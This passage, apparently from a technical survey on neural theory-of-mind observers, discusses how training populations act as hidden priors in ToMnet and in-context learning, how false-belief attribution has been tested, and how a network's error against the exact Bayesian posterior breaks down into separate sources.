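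Rabinowitz and colleagues then tested each ToMnet on the other species, and it predicted them less well than its own. The formula can be used to calculate the expected log loss when a network with the 0.01 prior sees an agent from the $\alpha=3$ species step left once. Its loss on the next action is 3.50, while the correct prior gives 1.60 and equal probabilities for all actions give 1.61, so the network would do far better if it ignored the observation. In the opposite case, a network with the prior of 3 has a loss of 1.40 on agents from the 0.01 species, compared with 0.21 for the correct prior. Treating erratic agents as consistent increases the loss more here, because it makes the network nearly certain about the wrong action.

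Another ToMnet trained on both species and learned to infer which one it was observing. When the two species are equally common, the correct probability of another step left after the first is halfway between 0.96 and 0.25, or 0.61. If the agent does step left again, the probability that it is from the consistent species rises from 50% to 79%. If it steps up instead, the probability falls to 5%. Statisticians call this *hierarchical inference* because the observer learns about the individual and its species at once.

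### Was the nearest object the favourite?

In the experiment with random agents, training on the wrong population makes an observer's predictions less accurate. In another ToMnet experiment, the training population affects what an observer should conclude about an agent's preferences.

Rabinowitz and colleagues took the planners from the four-object gridworld and raised the penalty for each move from 0.01 to 0.5 for 20% of them. Two extra steps then cancelled out about the whole reward for an agent's favourite object, so these agents generally went for the closest object. ToMnet received up to five past episodes of each agent. In one example, an agent had taken a long path to the orange object, and ToMnet predicted that it would go for orange from anywhere in a new maze. In another, an agent had taken a nearby green object, and ToMnet predicted that it would generally take whatever was near.

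An idealised version gives exact numbers. Suppose a share $s$ of agents always take the nearest object and the rest always take their favourite, wherever it is. The favourite is equally likely to be any of the four objects, so it is the nearest one a quarter of the time. An observer sees an agent take the nearest object. If that object is the favourite, both kinds of agent take it. If it is not, only the first kind does. The probability that the object is the agent's favourite is therefore

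$$\frac{\tfrac14}{\tfrac14+\tfrac34 s}=\frac{1}{1+3s}.$$

For the same agent, maze and path, this is 62.5% with $s=20\%$ and 40% with $s=50\%$. An observer trained on the first population and used on the second would output 62.5% and be right 40% of the time.

If the same object is far away in the next maze, only an agent that always pursues its favourite will go for it again. The probability that the agent will do so is 50% in the first population and 20% in the second. An assistant that can carry the object to the agent should instead use the probability that the object is the agent's favourite, 62.5% or 40%, because distance no longer matters to the agent. ToMnet was trained to predict what agents will consume, so its output corresponds to the 50% and 20%.

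### Choices that act as a prior

The share of agents with high move costs is an obvious setting, but many others have the same kind of effect, and most look like technical details of the simulator. These are the main ones in ToMnet's experiments with planning agents.

| Choice | Setting | Assumption that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Menu of goals | Consume one of four objects | No agent wants to patrol, wait or keep away from something |
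| Strength of preference | Dirichlet with concentration 0.01 | Almost every agent has one clear favourite |
| Costs | 0.01 per move, or 0.5 for 20% of agents in one experiment | Agents find walking either cheap or very expensive |
| Degree of rationality | Value iteration, with ties broken at random | No detour is a mistake |
| Kinds of bias | None | No agent is forgetful, impatient or short-sighted |
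| Environments | 0 to 4 random walls, objects in random places | A favourite is no likelier to be near than far |

The environments matter because they determine what an action reveals. In a shop that puts popular goods by the entrance, the nearest item is the favourite more than a quarter of the time, so the formula above would need a different number.

Agents that learn by trial and error develop habits that nobody chose, such as following the wall on their left or the wall on their right. How common each habit was in ToMnet's prior depended on which random seeds the researchers kept.

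Learning a prior from a training population also lets the network pick up regularities that its designer missed and so could not have written into an explicit prior. If the training agents are a fair sample of the agents the network will meet, their hidden prior may be better than anything a person could write down. When the population is simulated, though, the designer has in effect chosen the prior, possibly without examining it.

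### Goals that no training agent had

If no training agent has a certain goal, that goal's prior probability is zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the posterior is also zero, however much evidence accumulates. A rare goal is much less of a problem. In the corridor, a goal held by 1% of agents starts at odds of 1 to 99, and three or four extra steps towards it offset those odds.

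The observer's report instead depends on which known goal fits best. Suppose a guard patrols the middle of the corridor, stepping left, then right, then left again. The steps cancel out, so after 100 of them the posterior is still 50% blue and 50% pink. Both explanations fit the steps badly by then, but Bayes' rule only compares them with each other. The bad fit does show up in the forecasts, where the average log loss is 0.92 on the guard's steps, compared with about 0.50 for an ordinary agent with a clear goal. A designer who monitors the loss can notice that something is wrong, but can't tell from it what the guard is doing.

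The observer's predictions may also give no sign that its inference is wrong. If an agent walks left to leave by a door next to the blue object, the observer assigns the usual 98.5% probability to blue as the goal after three steps, and every step matches its predictions.

Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, distinguish cases that are merely missing from training from "substantially" new ones, which cause trouble because they require behaviour unlike that of any predictor in the training mixture. A coin with a bias of exactly 0.2137 may never have appeared in training, but it causes no trouble if all the biases around it did. An agent that likes blue slightly less than any training agent did is probably harmless too. The guard and the agent at the door are substantially new, and the network may need different weights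 to recognise them.

### Changing the prior after training

In inverse planning, changing the prior takes only one edit to the program. Anyone can also read the prior and object to it.

A network's prior can be inspected only indirectly. ToMnet's predictions for an agent with no past episodes show the average behaviour it expects from the population, but not how the members vary. For example, before the first observation, it predicts a probability of 0.20 for every action in both species of random agent, even though the species differ in how much their members vary.

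Some changes are still possible without retraining. If the network outputs a posterior over goals and the designer knows how common each goal was in training, then

$$P_{\text{new}}(g\mid h)\;\propto\;q(g\mid h)\,\frac{P_{\text{new}}(g)}{P_{\text{train}}(g)}$$

gives the posterior for a new mix of goals. If agents that want pink become ten times as common in the corridor, this turns the 98.5% for blue into the correct 86%. But the formula assumes that agents with a given goal still behave as they did in training. In the example with the nearest object, each object is the favourite of a quarter of the agents in both populations. The correction factor is 1, and the answer stays at 62.5% when it should be 40%. What changed was the share of agents that find walking expensive, and a network that reports only favourites gives the designer no way to correct for that.

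*Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Oermann and Cho, 2026) proposes a more flexible remedy, which is to supply the prior as examples. The transformer first reads 20 small datasets from related tasks and then the data for the task at hand. In training, the distribution of tasks changes from one sequence to the next, so the network learns to estimate the current distribution from the 20 datasets. For an observer of agents, these datasets would correspond to a few episodes from each of 20 other members of the new population.

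On synthetic tasks whose priors lay within the training range, this network nearly matched exact hierarchical inference. A version without the extra datasets did clearly worse on a classification task with 5 examples, but caught up as the number of examples rose to 20. The prior matters most when data are scarce, and theory-of-mind networks are meant for such cases. Zhu and colleagues also describe two recent methods that accept a prior directly, as a histogram or a mixture of bell curves. These methods require the user to know which hidden quantities matter.

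Their test on real weather data shows the risk. The task was to predict air temperature from place, time and elevation, with other periods in the same region as extra datasets. When the training data covered all of 2019, two extra datasets improved the test loss from −2.02 to −2.33 (lower is better) and helped about as much on data from 2020. When the network trained on the first half of the year and was tested on the second, the extra datasets worsened the loss from −0.39 to 7.13. The version with extra datasets had looked much better than the one without on data from the last two weeks of the first half, so someone who checked only those weeks would have picked the wrong version.

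Examples cannot impose every prior. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on coins with every bias equally common, then looked for an opening sequence that would adapt them to a world with just two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. This amounts to turning the observer that counts steps into the one that infers goals. After 31 steps left and 30 right, counting gives a 51% chance of another step left, while goal inference gives 68%. Adjusting the weights worked, but no opening sequence worked well enough, because more evidence tends to concentrate the posterior on a single bias and cannot leave it split between two.

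### Widening the population

The simplest precaution is to train on more kinds of agents than the network is likely to meet. ToMnet's mixture of species is a small example. Training on a wider population makes inference slower at first (one step left justified a confidence of only 0.61 instead of 0.96), but a few observations can make up much of the difference. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, Wakayama and Suzuki (2025) proved for mixtures of regression tasks that the error from not knowing the type of task shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, though it starts higher for rare types. The proof assumes that each example, on average, favours the true type over the others.

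Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of widening the training population by training networks on narrower or wider ranges of task distributions, which differed in how often extreme tasks occurred. A network trained only on the mildest distribution worked on moderately more extreme ones but failed beyond that. One trained on nearly the whole range made close to the best possible predictions throughout. Exact hierarchical inference with the same training range succeeded and failed on almost the same distributions. The limit therefore came mostly from the training population, and a better network would not have removed it.

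*Learning Universal Predictors* trains networks on a very broad population, the output of randomly generated programs, but even this prior is not neutral. In the classical scheme that Ortega and colleagues describe, a program's prior probability halves with each additional bit of length. Short programs therefore dominate, and human preferences and mistakes may not be common among them.

Further training can also add new types of agent, but training on the new type alone is risky. Nguyen and colleagues found this when they trained their networks on one type of agent at a time.

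### In-context learning under distribution shift

Large language models can learn a task from a few examples in their prompt, without changing their weights. This *in-context learning* has the same structure as ToMnet's use of past episodes, and much of the recent theory about hidden priors comes from studying it. Genewein and colleagues describe language models as implicitly meta-trained on an unknown and complex distribution. If such a model is used to observe agents, its training population is the behaviour described in its training text, in proportions that nobody chose.

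Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, proved a bound that separates two effects of a shift. Let $\pi$ be the distribution of tasks in training and $\mu$ the one in use. For regression tasks with values between $-R$ and $R$, the excess error is at most

$$4R\sqrt{\big(\chi^2(\mu,\pi)+1\big)\,\varepsilon}\;+\;2\,E_\mu.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the network's shortfall against the exact posterior on the training distribution, and $E_\mu$ is the error that the exact posterior, computed with the training prior, makes on the new tasks. The factor $\chi^2(\mu,\pi)+1$ equals $\sum\mu^2/\pi$ over all types of task. If there are two types and the share of one rises from 20% in training to 50% in the new tasks, the factor is $0.5^2/0.2+0.5^2/0.8\approx1.56$, and the first term grows by a quarter.

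More training can make the first term arbitrarily small, but only more observations of the task at hand can shrink the second, which includes errors like reporting 62.5% instead of 40%. If a type has a share of zero in training, the factor is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The robustness that Ma and colleagues proved therefore applies to changes in the proportions of familiar tasks.

The inputs can also shift while the distribution of tasks stays fixed, which is comparable to placing familiar agents in unfamiliar mazes. Wakayama and Suzuki showed that, in this case, the network's departure from the Bayesian answer grows at most in proportion to the distance between the old and new inputs. The bound is reassuring for small shifts but allows large errors for large ones.

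Such errors occur in experiments. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer that learned to approximate likelihood-ratio tests, which compare how well two hypotheses explain the data. When an irrelevant shift in the data was three times as large as in training, accuracy fell from about 78% to 64%, and the correlation between the network's output and the true log-likelihood ratio fell from 0.86 to 0.57. The network had apparently learned a rule that resembles the correct one only near its training data.

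Even a longer series of observations can count as a shift. In *Universal priors* (2026), a transformer trained on sequences of length $n$ closely matched the Bayesian answer at that length. On sequences of length $n_{\text{test}}$, it behaved as if the likelihood had been raised to the power $n/n_{\text{test}}$. Suppose a network in the corridor example had this property and had trained on 10 steps. Over 40 steps, each step left would multiply the odds by $4^{1/4}\approx1.4$ instead of 4, so the 40 steps would carry no more weight than 10.

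Researchers still dispute how Bayesian such networks are, even without any shift. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied transformers trained to choose between options with unknown payoffs. A Bayesian system must give the same answer to two histories that carry the same evidence, such as the same rewards in a different order. Its current probabilities must also equal the average of its future ones, weighted by how likely it thinks each future is. The transformers failed nearly every test of these properties, and designing them to ignore order did not fix the other failures. With 5,000 samples per test, even small deviations count as failures, so the tests are better at detecting departures from Bayes' rule than at measuring their size. Some of the networks that failed still made decisions about as good as those of a true Bayesian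 method, so good decisions are weak evidence that the probabilities behind them are sound.

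## Attributing beliefs and desires, and testing the attribution

Good predictions are also weak evidence that an observer has worked out what an agent believes. Suppose a student stops eating at their usual café. The student may have tired of it or wrongly believe it has closed. Both explanations predict that the student will eat lunch somewhere else tomorrow, but telling the student that the café is open would help only if they believed it had closed.

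The Sally-Anne test is the classic test of whether someone can attribute a false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. An onlooker who saw everything has to say where Sally will look for the marble when she returns.

An observer may predict only that Sally will go to the basket. Its output may also include her belief that the marble is there. It may also contain a variable for that belief that feeds into its predictions, so a researcher can change the variable and check whether the predictions change correctly. An observer with one of these abilities does not necessarily have the others.

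### Objects that move out of sight

ToMnet's version of the test uses the mazes with a subgoal. When an agent steps on the subgoal, there is a 10% chance that the four other objects instantly swap places. The agents are the sighted ones with memory. They see a 5-by-5 window, so they notice a swap only if it happens within two squares of them. If they miss it, their next step is the same as if nothing had happened. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 40 of these agents and tested it on 40 others. ToMnet's input included every swap.

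In scenes that the researchers built by hand, an agent sees its favourite blue object, walks away from it to reach the subgoal, and would then normally turn back to the left. The length of the walk determines whether the agent can still see the blue object when the swap happens. The effect of a swap is the relative drop in the probability of turning back:

$$\Delta=\frac{\pi(\text{left}\mid\text{no swap})-\pi(\text{left}\mid\text{swap})}{\pi(\text{left}\mid\text{no swap})}.$$

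For example, if a swap reduces this probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the effect is 75%. The agents' own probability fell sharply when they could see the swap and did not change when they couldn't. ToMnet's predictions showed the same pattern.

The researchers then repeated the comparison in randomly generated mazes, using episodes in which the agent had seen its favourite object on the way to the subgoal. ToMnet again predicted that agents would respond more to nearby swaps than to distant ones. Swaps outside the agents' window did not affect their next step, but ToMnet predicted that some of them would. It also rightly predicted that agents that missed a swap would correct their course later.

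The pattern appeared even when ToMnet's training episodes contained no swaps, although the agents themselves had learned to act in mazes with swaps. Rabinowitz and colleagues found this the most surprising result. They concluded that watching competent agents with a limited view is enough for an observer to learn that agents act on their own picture of the world, which may be mistaken.

### Belief or distance?

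A simpler explanation is that ToMnet learned that nearby changes matter more to agents than distant ones. This would produce the same decline with distance, and it fits the soft boundary at least as well as belief attribution. All the agents in this experiment had the same window, so an observer that tracked what they could see should have learned a sharp edge at two squares.

The distance rule alone is not quite enough. After an unseen swap, the map that ToMnet receives shows the blue object in its new place, yet ToMnet still predicts that the agent will turn back towards the old place. It must therefore have kept some information about the earlier map, presumably through the mental state net. A rule that would work is to predict from the old map and update it only for changes close to the agent. In these mazes, that is almost the same as tracking beliefs, because distance alone determines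 what an agent sees.

Training without swaps shows that ToMnet had not memorised how agents behave after missing a swap, but it does not settle the question. The old and new maps were always identical in that training, so the loss never determined which one the network should use when they differ.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained ToMnet on agents with windows of different sizes, and it had to infer each agent's window size from past behaviour. It predicted that agents with larger windows would respond to swaps further away, so it was not applying a single fixed distance to every agent. It had learned something about what each agent can perceive, although a rule such as "this agent responds to changes within four squares" would be enough to explain the result.

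Researchers who study animals have the same difficulty. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) describes their "logical problem", which is that an animal that seems to read minds may only be reading behaviour. Some researchers hold that this simpler hypothesis must be rejected before mind reading is accepted. The two are hard to tell apart because even an animal that does read minds has to rely on observable behaviour.

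Situations in which belief attribution and a distance rule predict different behaviour help to distinguish them. *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?* (2018) recounts an experiment in which a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee competed for food in a space with two walls. The subordinate got more food when the dominant animal could not see one of the pieces. The paper adapts this task for artificial agents. A similar test for ToMnet would use agents that cannot see through walls, and put a wall between the agent and a swap two squares away. A distance rule predicts that the agent will react to the swap, while belief attribution predicts that it won't, because it cannot see the swap.

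A second useful test would be to move an object the agent has never seen. An observer relying on the old map would expect the agent to head for the object's old position, but the agent has no reason to go there. The random mazes could not show this difference, because the researchers kept only episodes in which the agent had seen its favourite object.

Researchers can also build models of the simpler explanations and compare them directly. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) compares its model with several limited observer models. One assumes that the agent knows everything, and another assumes that agents always move physically closer to their goal, even when they first need to fetch a key.

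### Beliefs, photographs and Python variables

Many language models can solve the Sally-Anne test when it is presented as a written story. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied the internals of two such models to find out how they do it. They mostly analysed Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and its owner later moves it to Juniper Lane, with or without Alice noticing. In matching stories, someone photographs the truck before or after the move, and the model has to say where the photograph shows it. There are also matching Python programs, where a later change to `a` affects `b` if the program set `b = a`, but not if it set `b = a.copy()`. In each case, the model has to work out whether a record is out of date.

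Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in the text. Sahin and colleagues copied the output of individual heads from one prompt to another and measured how much the answer changed. Heads in layers 29 to 35 mainly signalled whether the record was out of date, and heads in later layers looked up the answer. Mostly the same heads carried the out-of-date signal in all three tasks. Across all 1,920 heads, the effects of copying in the belief task correlated at 0.87 with those in the code task and at 0.76 with those in the photograph task.

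The signal also transfers between tasks. The researchers computed the average difference between out-of-date and up-to-date photographs in 22 of these heads, and added it while the model was answering questions about beliefs. This shifted the log odds of the answer by 23.2, compared with 20.9 for a difference computed from the belief stories. Transfer to the code task was weaker, with 36–39% of the effect of the code task's own signal.

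A model can therefore pass this test with a general mechanism for spotting outdated records. Sahin and colleagues do not rule out that the models also have mechanisms specific to beliefs. A general mechanism is good enough for a system that has to act on the inference, as long as the false beliefs are outdated ones. But a student who believes a false rumour that the café closed holds a belief that was never true. Sahin and colleagues did not test such cases, but they suggest testing a character who receives false information as a next step.

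### Reporting beliefs

ToMnet's original outputs cover only behaviour. To make it report beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues first gave each agent an extra output. At every step, this output states the probability that an object is in each of the 121 squares, or absent. ToMnet then learned to predict these reports from the agent's behaviour, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{belief}}=-\sum_k\sum_s b_k(s)\log\hat b_k(s),$$

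where $b_k(s)$ is the probability that the agent gives to object $k$ being in place $s$, and $\hat b_k(s)$ is ToMnet's prediction of it.

ToMnet correctly predicted that a visible swap would change an agent's reported beliefs and that an invisible one would not, though again without a sharp boundary between the two cases. It also predicted that agents with smaller windows would hold false beliefs more often. With an information bottleneck, its character embeddings clearly separated blind agents and those with 3-by-3 windows, but hardly distinguished 7-by-7 from 9-by-9 windows, which lead to similar behaviour.

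These labels have a weakness because an agent's reports do not influence its actions, although both come from the same memory. An agent could report that the blue object is on the left but walk to the right, and ToMnet would learn to predict both. Correctly predicting the reports therefore does not show that the reported beliefs explain the behaviour.

Rabinowitz and colleagues gave two reasons why the method will probably not scale. It needs labels for what others believe, and nobody can read beliefs directly outside a simulator. It also needs a separate output for every belief, which is feasible for the locations of five objects but not for everything a person might be right or wrong about.

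They suggested that an observer might get labels from its own mental states, even if these are biased and noisy. Bianco, Rigato and colleagues tried this in a similar gridworld in *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024). An actor searches for a target that it can see only within a 5-by-5 window, and its planner keeps an explicit probability for each possible target location. An observer with the same kind of planner can record its own beliefs while it acts and learn how they relate to its behaviour. The researchers compared a network trained to predict beliefs, actions and targets with one trained without beliefs.

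Learning about beliefs improved target prediction by at most 1.9 percentage points overall, from 67.6% to 69.5%. When the actor could not see the target, so that its beliefs mattered most, the largest gain was 7 points, from 51.1% to 58.2%. Random guessing among the four objects would be correct 25% of the time. The benefit was greatest with moderate amounts of training data and faded with more. Bianco and colleagues suggest that the extra task acts mostly as regularisation, which makes the network less likely to memorise its examples. The approach still worked for actors whose abilities differed from the observer's, with slightly lower accuracy.

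*MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the observer's own experience. The system learns to infer its own goals and beliefs from its actions, then applies the same inference to its teammates without labels for their goals or beliefs. Training checks that the inferred goals and beliefs reproduce the original actions when fed back into the system's own policy. This check can rule out a bad explanation but not decide between two that both reproduce the actions.

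Wang and colleagues also proved that their method picks the right goal from a known list if the other agent's behaviour is close enough to what the observer would do with that goal. The permitted mismatch is half the gap in predicted behaviour between the true goal and the nearest alternative. MetaMind had the highest win rate on 9 of 13 maps of the computer game StarCraft. The experiments do not measure whether the beliefs it inferred were correct, and a team can win even if they are wrong.

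Language offers a way around the fixed list of outputs, because a question can name any belief. In *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, Wang and Wang (2025) trained transformers only on questions about what one character in a Sally-Anne story believes, and the networks learned to answer nearly all of them. They then asked what one character thinks another believes, such as what Oliver thinks Jack believes. With three containers to choose from, the networks were right 56–79% of the time, depending on how complicated the story was, compared with 33% for guessing. However, a network could beat guessing while ignoring Oliver, because Jack's own belief is the correct answer whenever Oliver is right about Jack.

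### A belief that researchers can edit

Doering and colleagues tested Structured Machine Theory of Mind, a framework with editable variables for beliefs and desires, on simulated pedestrians. The simulator has 24 destinations, four in each of six categories such as food, study and exercise. Each agent has fixed preferences and a list of the destinations it believes are open. Every destination is open, so the only false belief an agent can have is that a destination is closed.

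For each walk, the simulator draws a category $d$ from the agent's preferences. It then draws a destination $g$ from the places in that category that the agent believes are open:

$$P(g\mid d,b)=\frac{b_g\,w_g}{\sum_{j\in d}b_j\,w_j}.$$

Here $w_g$ is the agent's preference for $g$ within the category, and $b_g$ is 1 if the agent believes that $g$ is open and 0 otherwise. The agent then takes a nearly shortest path to the place it chooses. Suppose an agent normally eats 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of its meals at four cafés. If it believes the first one is closed, it eats 50%, 25% and 25% of its meals at the others. "Desire" means how often the agent would choose each place if it believed everything was open, not how much it would gain from going there.

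The network processes ten past walks to estimate the agent's preferences $\hat\pi$. It compares them with the five most recent walks to estimate its beliefs $\hat b$, since an agent that stops visiting a favourite place may believe that it is closed. A final network then predicts the destination from

$$[\hat\pi,\;\hat b,\;z_\tau],$$

where $z_\tau$ summarises the current path. This is the bottleneck. Past walks can influence the prediction only through the estimated preferences and beliefs, so a researcher can edit either one and run the final network again. The current path bypasses the bottleneck, however, and may reveal the destination by itself.

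The training data consist of 2,040 walks by 15 agents, with labels for preferences, beliefs and destinations. The results below are the percentage of new walks by the same agents for which the top prediction among the 24 destinations was correct.

| Observer | Half the path | Full path |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck network | 36.3% | 55.6% |
| Same labels, no bottleneck | 31.5% | 47.9% |
| Past walks, no labels for mental states | 31.5% | 45.8% |
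| Current path only | 28.0% | 44.4% |
| Informed Bayesian planner | 34.8% | 93.1% |

The Bayesian planner combines the agent's past visits with a model of how pedestrians move. When half the path is visible, the bottleneck network is slightly more accurate than the planner. Once the whole path is visible, the planner can usually identify where the path ends. The network averages its representation over all the steps, which reduces the influence of the last one, and it is less accurate with the full path than with 90% of it. The planner has no variable for beliefs, so its high score is not evidence of how well an observer can infer them.

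The advantage of the bottleneck is also less certain than the table suggests. In a separate comparison with five random seeds, the network without the bottleneck did better (25.3% versus 19.6%). Doering and colleagues therefore claim only that the bottleneck makes beliefs and desires editable while keeping predictions competitive.

### How well the network infers beliefs

The network classified 76.1% of the beliefs correctly, but agents believe on average that only 13.5% of places are closed. An observer that reported every place as open would be right 86.5% of the time. (The network does worse partly because its training penalises a missed closure five times as heavily as a false alarm.)

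The F1 score for false beliefs is more informative. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of reported closures that the agent believes in, and recall, the share of believed closures that the network reports. The network scored 33.3%. Doering and colleagues compare this with 0% for an observer that reports everything as open. An observer that reports everything as closed is a harder baseline, with a precision of 13.5% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 24%.

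Some of the difficulty lies in the evidence itself. Take the agent that normally chooses its favourite café for 60% of its meals, and suppose that any café has a 13.5% chance of being on its list of closures. If the agent goes elsewhere for one meal, the probability that it believes its favourite is closed is

$$\frac{0.135}{0.135+0.865\times0.4}\approx28\%.$$

After five such meals it is 94%. But the network receives only five recent walks, which cover all six categories, so they will often include one meal or none.

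Doering and colleagues also trained networks in a simulator with more false beliefs, where F1 on test walks rose from 39% to 52%. They conclude that the rarity of closures explains much of the low score. However, reporting everything as closed also scores higher in that simulator, with an F1 of 46% instead of 24%, so the network's lead over this trivial strategy shrank from about 15 points to 6.5.

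When the researchers removed the belief variable and the encoder for recent walks, accuracy at predicting destinations changed by less than one percentage point, whereas removing preferences lowered it substantially. So a high score for predicting destinations is almost no evidence that this network has inferred beliefs correctly.

### Changing desires and beliefs

The editable variables allow a more direct test. Doering and colleagues first kept the observed half of a path fixed, changed one variable and looked at the new prediction. To change desires, they replaced the agent's estimated preferences with a set that gave equal weight to the four places in one category and none to the rest. This raised that category's predicted probability by an average of 34 percentage points for familiar agents and about the same for new ones. A milder edit, using average preferences estimated from other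 walks, raised it by about 15 points.

To change beliefs, the researchers took walks to one of the agent's three favourite places and marked the actual destination as closed and the other three places in its category as open. Agents in the simulator never set out for a place they believe is closed, so the destination's probability should have dropped to zero. It fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points for familiar agents and 2.4 for new ones. When they averaged the results for each agent, so that many walks by one agent did not count as independent evidence, the drop remained clear for new agents ($p=0.0006$) but was borderline for familiar ones ($p=0.052$).

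These tests show that the predictions depend on the variables, which the design makes likely anyway. To check whether the network's prediction after an edit is also correct, Doering and colleagues gave the simulator's agent the same changed belief or desire, let it choose a destination again, and compared its choice with the prediction.

In the standard simulator, the network's first choice matched the agent's new destination in 8–10% of cases for both kinds of edit. The new destination was among the network's top five choices in 33–37% of cases. Random picks would give about 4% and 21%. With more false beliefs in the simulator, the results for changes of desire rose to 18–22% for the first choice and 43–47% for the top five, but the results for changes of belief did not clearly improve.

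In the standard simulator, editing the belief to mark the original destination as closed also failed to lower that destination's probability, which rose by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on average. An assistant that used this network to decide whether to tell someone that a café is open would be relying on a variable that has almost no correct influence on the network's predictions. The preferences are more usable, at least for predicting which kind of place an agent would choose.

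### What known mental states can prove

Simulator labels make it possible to measure such errors. In ordinary mobility data, nobody knows what the walkers believed, so a network might misclassify a change in routine as a belief without any sign of the mistake. The simulator records what every agent actually believed and how it behaved after its belief changed.

The labels specified which variables the network should find, so the results do not show that behaviour alone determines beliefs and desires, and Doering and colleagues do not claim that they do. The simulator also generates behaviour by the same scheme that is built into the network, in which a fixed preference and a fixed list of open places lead to a single destination. People change their minds on the way and hold beliefs that such a list leaves out, such as that a café will be crowded.

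To test belief attributions in real people, Doering and colleagues propose using events such as a transport disruption announced at a known time. Researchers could edit the network's belief variable to match the announcement and compare the predicted change in destinations with what travellers did. The test doesn't need labels for individual beliefs, but researchers must know how many travellers had heard the news.

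## How far the network's answer is from the correct posterior

A simulator that records true goals and beliefs shows how often an observer is wrong, but even a perfect observer is sometimes wrong. In the corridor, after three steps left, the probability that blue is the goal is 98.5%, so anyone who concludes "blue" will be wrong in 1.5% of such cases. A network should therefore be judged against the exact posterior, the answer that Bayes' rule gives for the same observations. The network's answer can differ from the exact posterior for four reasons, which need different remedies.

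### Four sources of error

Let $p(g\mid\tau)$ be the exact posterior over goals for a trajectory $\tau$, computed with the simulator that produced the training data, and let $q(g\mid\tau)$ be the trained network's answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is the network's extra log loss on that trajectory, and it has three parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_{\text{fit}})}_{\text{approximation gap}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_{\text{ideal}})-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_{\text{fit}})}_{\text{amortization gap}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_{\text{ideal}})}_{\text{training error}}.$$

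Here $q_{\text{fit}}$ is the best answer that the network's output format allows for this one trajectory. $q_{\text{ideal}}$ is the answer the same network would produce with the weights that are best for the whole training population.

The *approximation gap* appears when the output format is too simple to represent the posterior. Suppose the evidence shows that an agent believes exactly one of two cafés is closed, and either is equally likely. A network that gives each café a separate probability can do no better than 50% for each, which wrongly puts 25% on "both closed" and 25% on "neither". The divergence from the correct posterior is $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

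The *amortization gap* arises because the network uses the same weights for every trajectory. Some successors of ToMnet, for example, average their inputs, so one step left and three steps left in the corridor produce the same average, although the exact posteriors are 80% and 98.5%. If both cases are equally common in training, the best single answer for both is the mean, 89%. This leaves a gap of 0.07 nats after three steps left, which more training can't remove.

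*Training error* is what remains because the weights are not the ideal ones, for example because the network saw too few simulations.

The formula leaves out *simulator error*, because $p$ itself comes from the simulator. If the correct posterior for real agents is $p_{\text{real}}$, the network's divergence from it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{real}}\,\|\,q)=\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{real}}\,\|\,p)+\sum_g p_{\text{real}}(g\mid\tau)\log\frac{p(g\mid\tau)}{q(g\mid\tau)}.$$

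A network that reproduces $p$ perfectly still has the full error $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{real}}\,\|\,p)$. The sum can be negative, so a network's own error may happen to offset a fault in the simulator.

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured the approximation and amortization gaps in networks that summarise each image in a few hidden numbers. Their formula reverses the order of $p$ and $q$, and counts incomplete training as part of the amortization gap:

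$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)-\mathrm{KL}(q^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{amortization}}.$$

To find the best approximation $q^*$ for an image, they adjusted the approximation's parameters for that image alone until the result stopped improving. This took so much computation that they used only 1,000 images from each of the two simpler datasets and 100 from the hardest. These are the gaps, in nats, when the output is a separate normal distribution for each hidden number.

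| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Colour photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 |

A more flexible output format reduced the approximation gap for photographs to 1.60 but left an amortization gap of 42.12. Sharing one network across images accounted for more of the error when the images were harder. A larger network narrowed the amortization gap for images of clothing from 4.22 to 3.09.

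But Cremer and colleagues measured these gaps on the training images, where a larger network has an advantage. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that a network that is too flexible fits its training examples but does worse on new ones, and recommends limiting its capacity. Networks trained on few simulations also tend to be too certain, as Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026) note in *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*.

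### When the network gives 70% instead of 90%

Suppose the exact posterior is 90% for blue and 10% for pink, and a network gives 70% and 30%. The divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.7}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.3}\approx0.226-0.110\approx0.12\text{ nats}.$$

A network that assigns probabilities to discrete goals can output any set of probabilities that add up to 1. Fitted to this trajectory alone, it would give exactly 90% and 10%, so the approximation gap is zero. The 0.12 nats must therefore come from the amortization gap or from training error. The designer can check for training error by training the same network for longer on more simulations and seeing whether the 0.12 nats disappear. If they remain however long it trains, the network probably needs a different architecture, such as one that uses a sum instead of an average.

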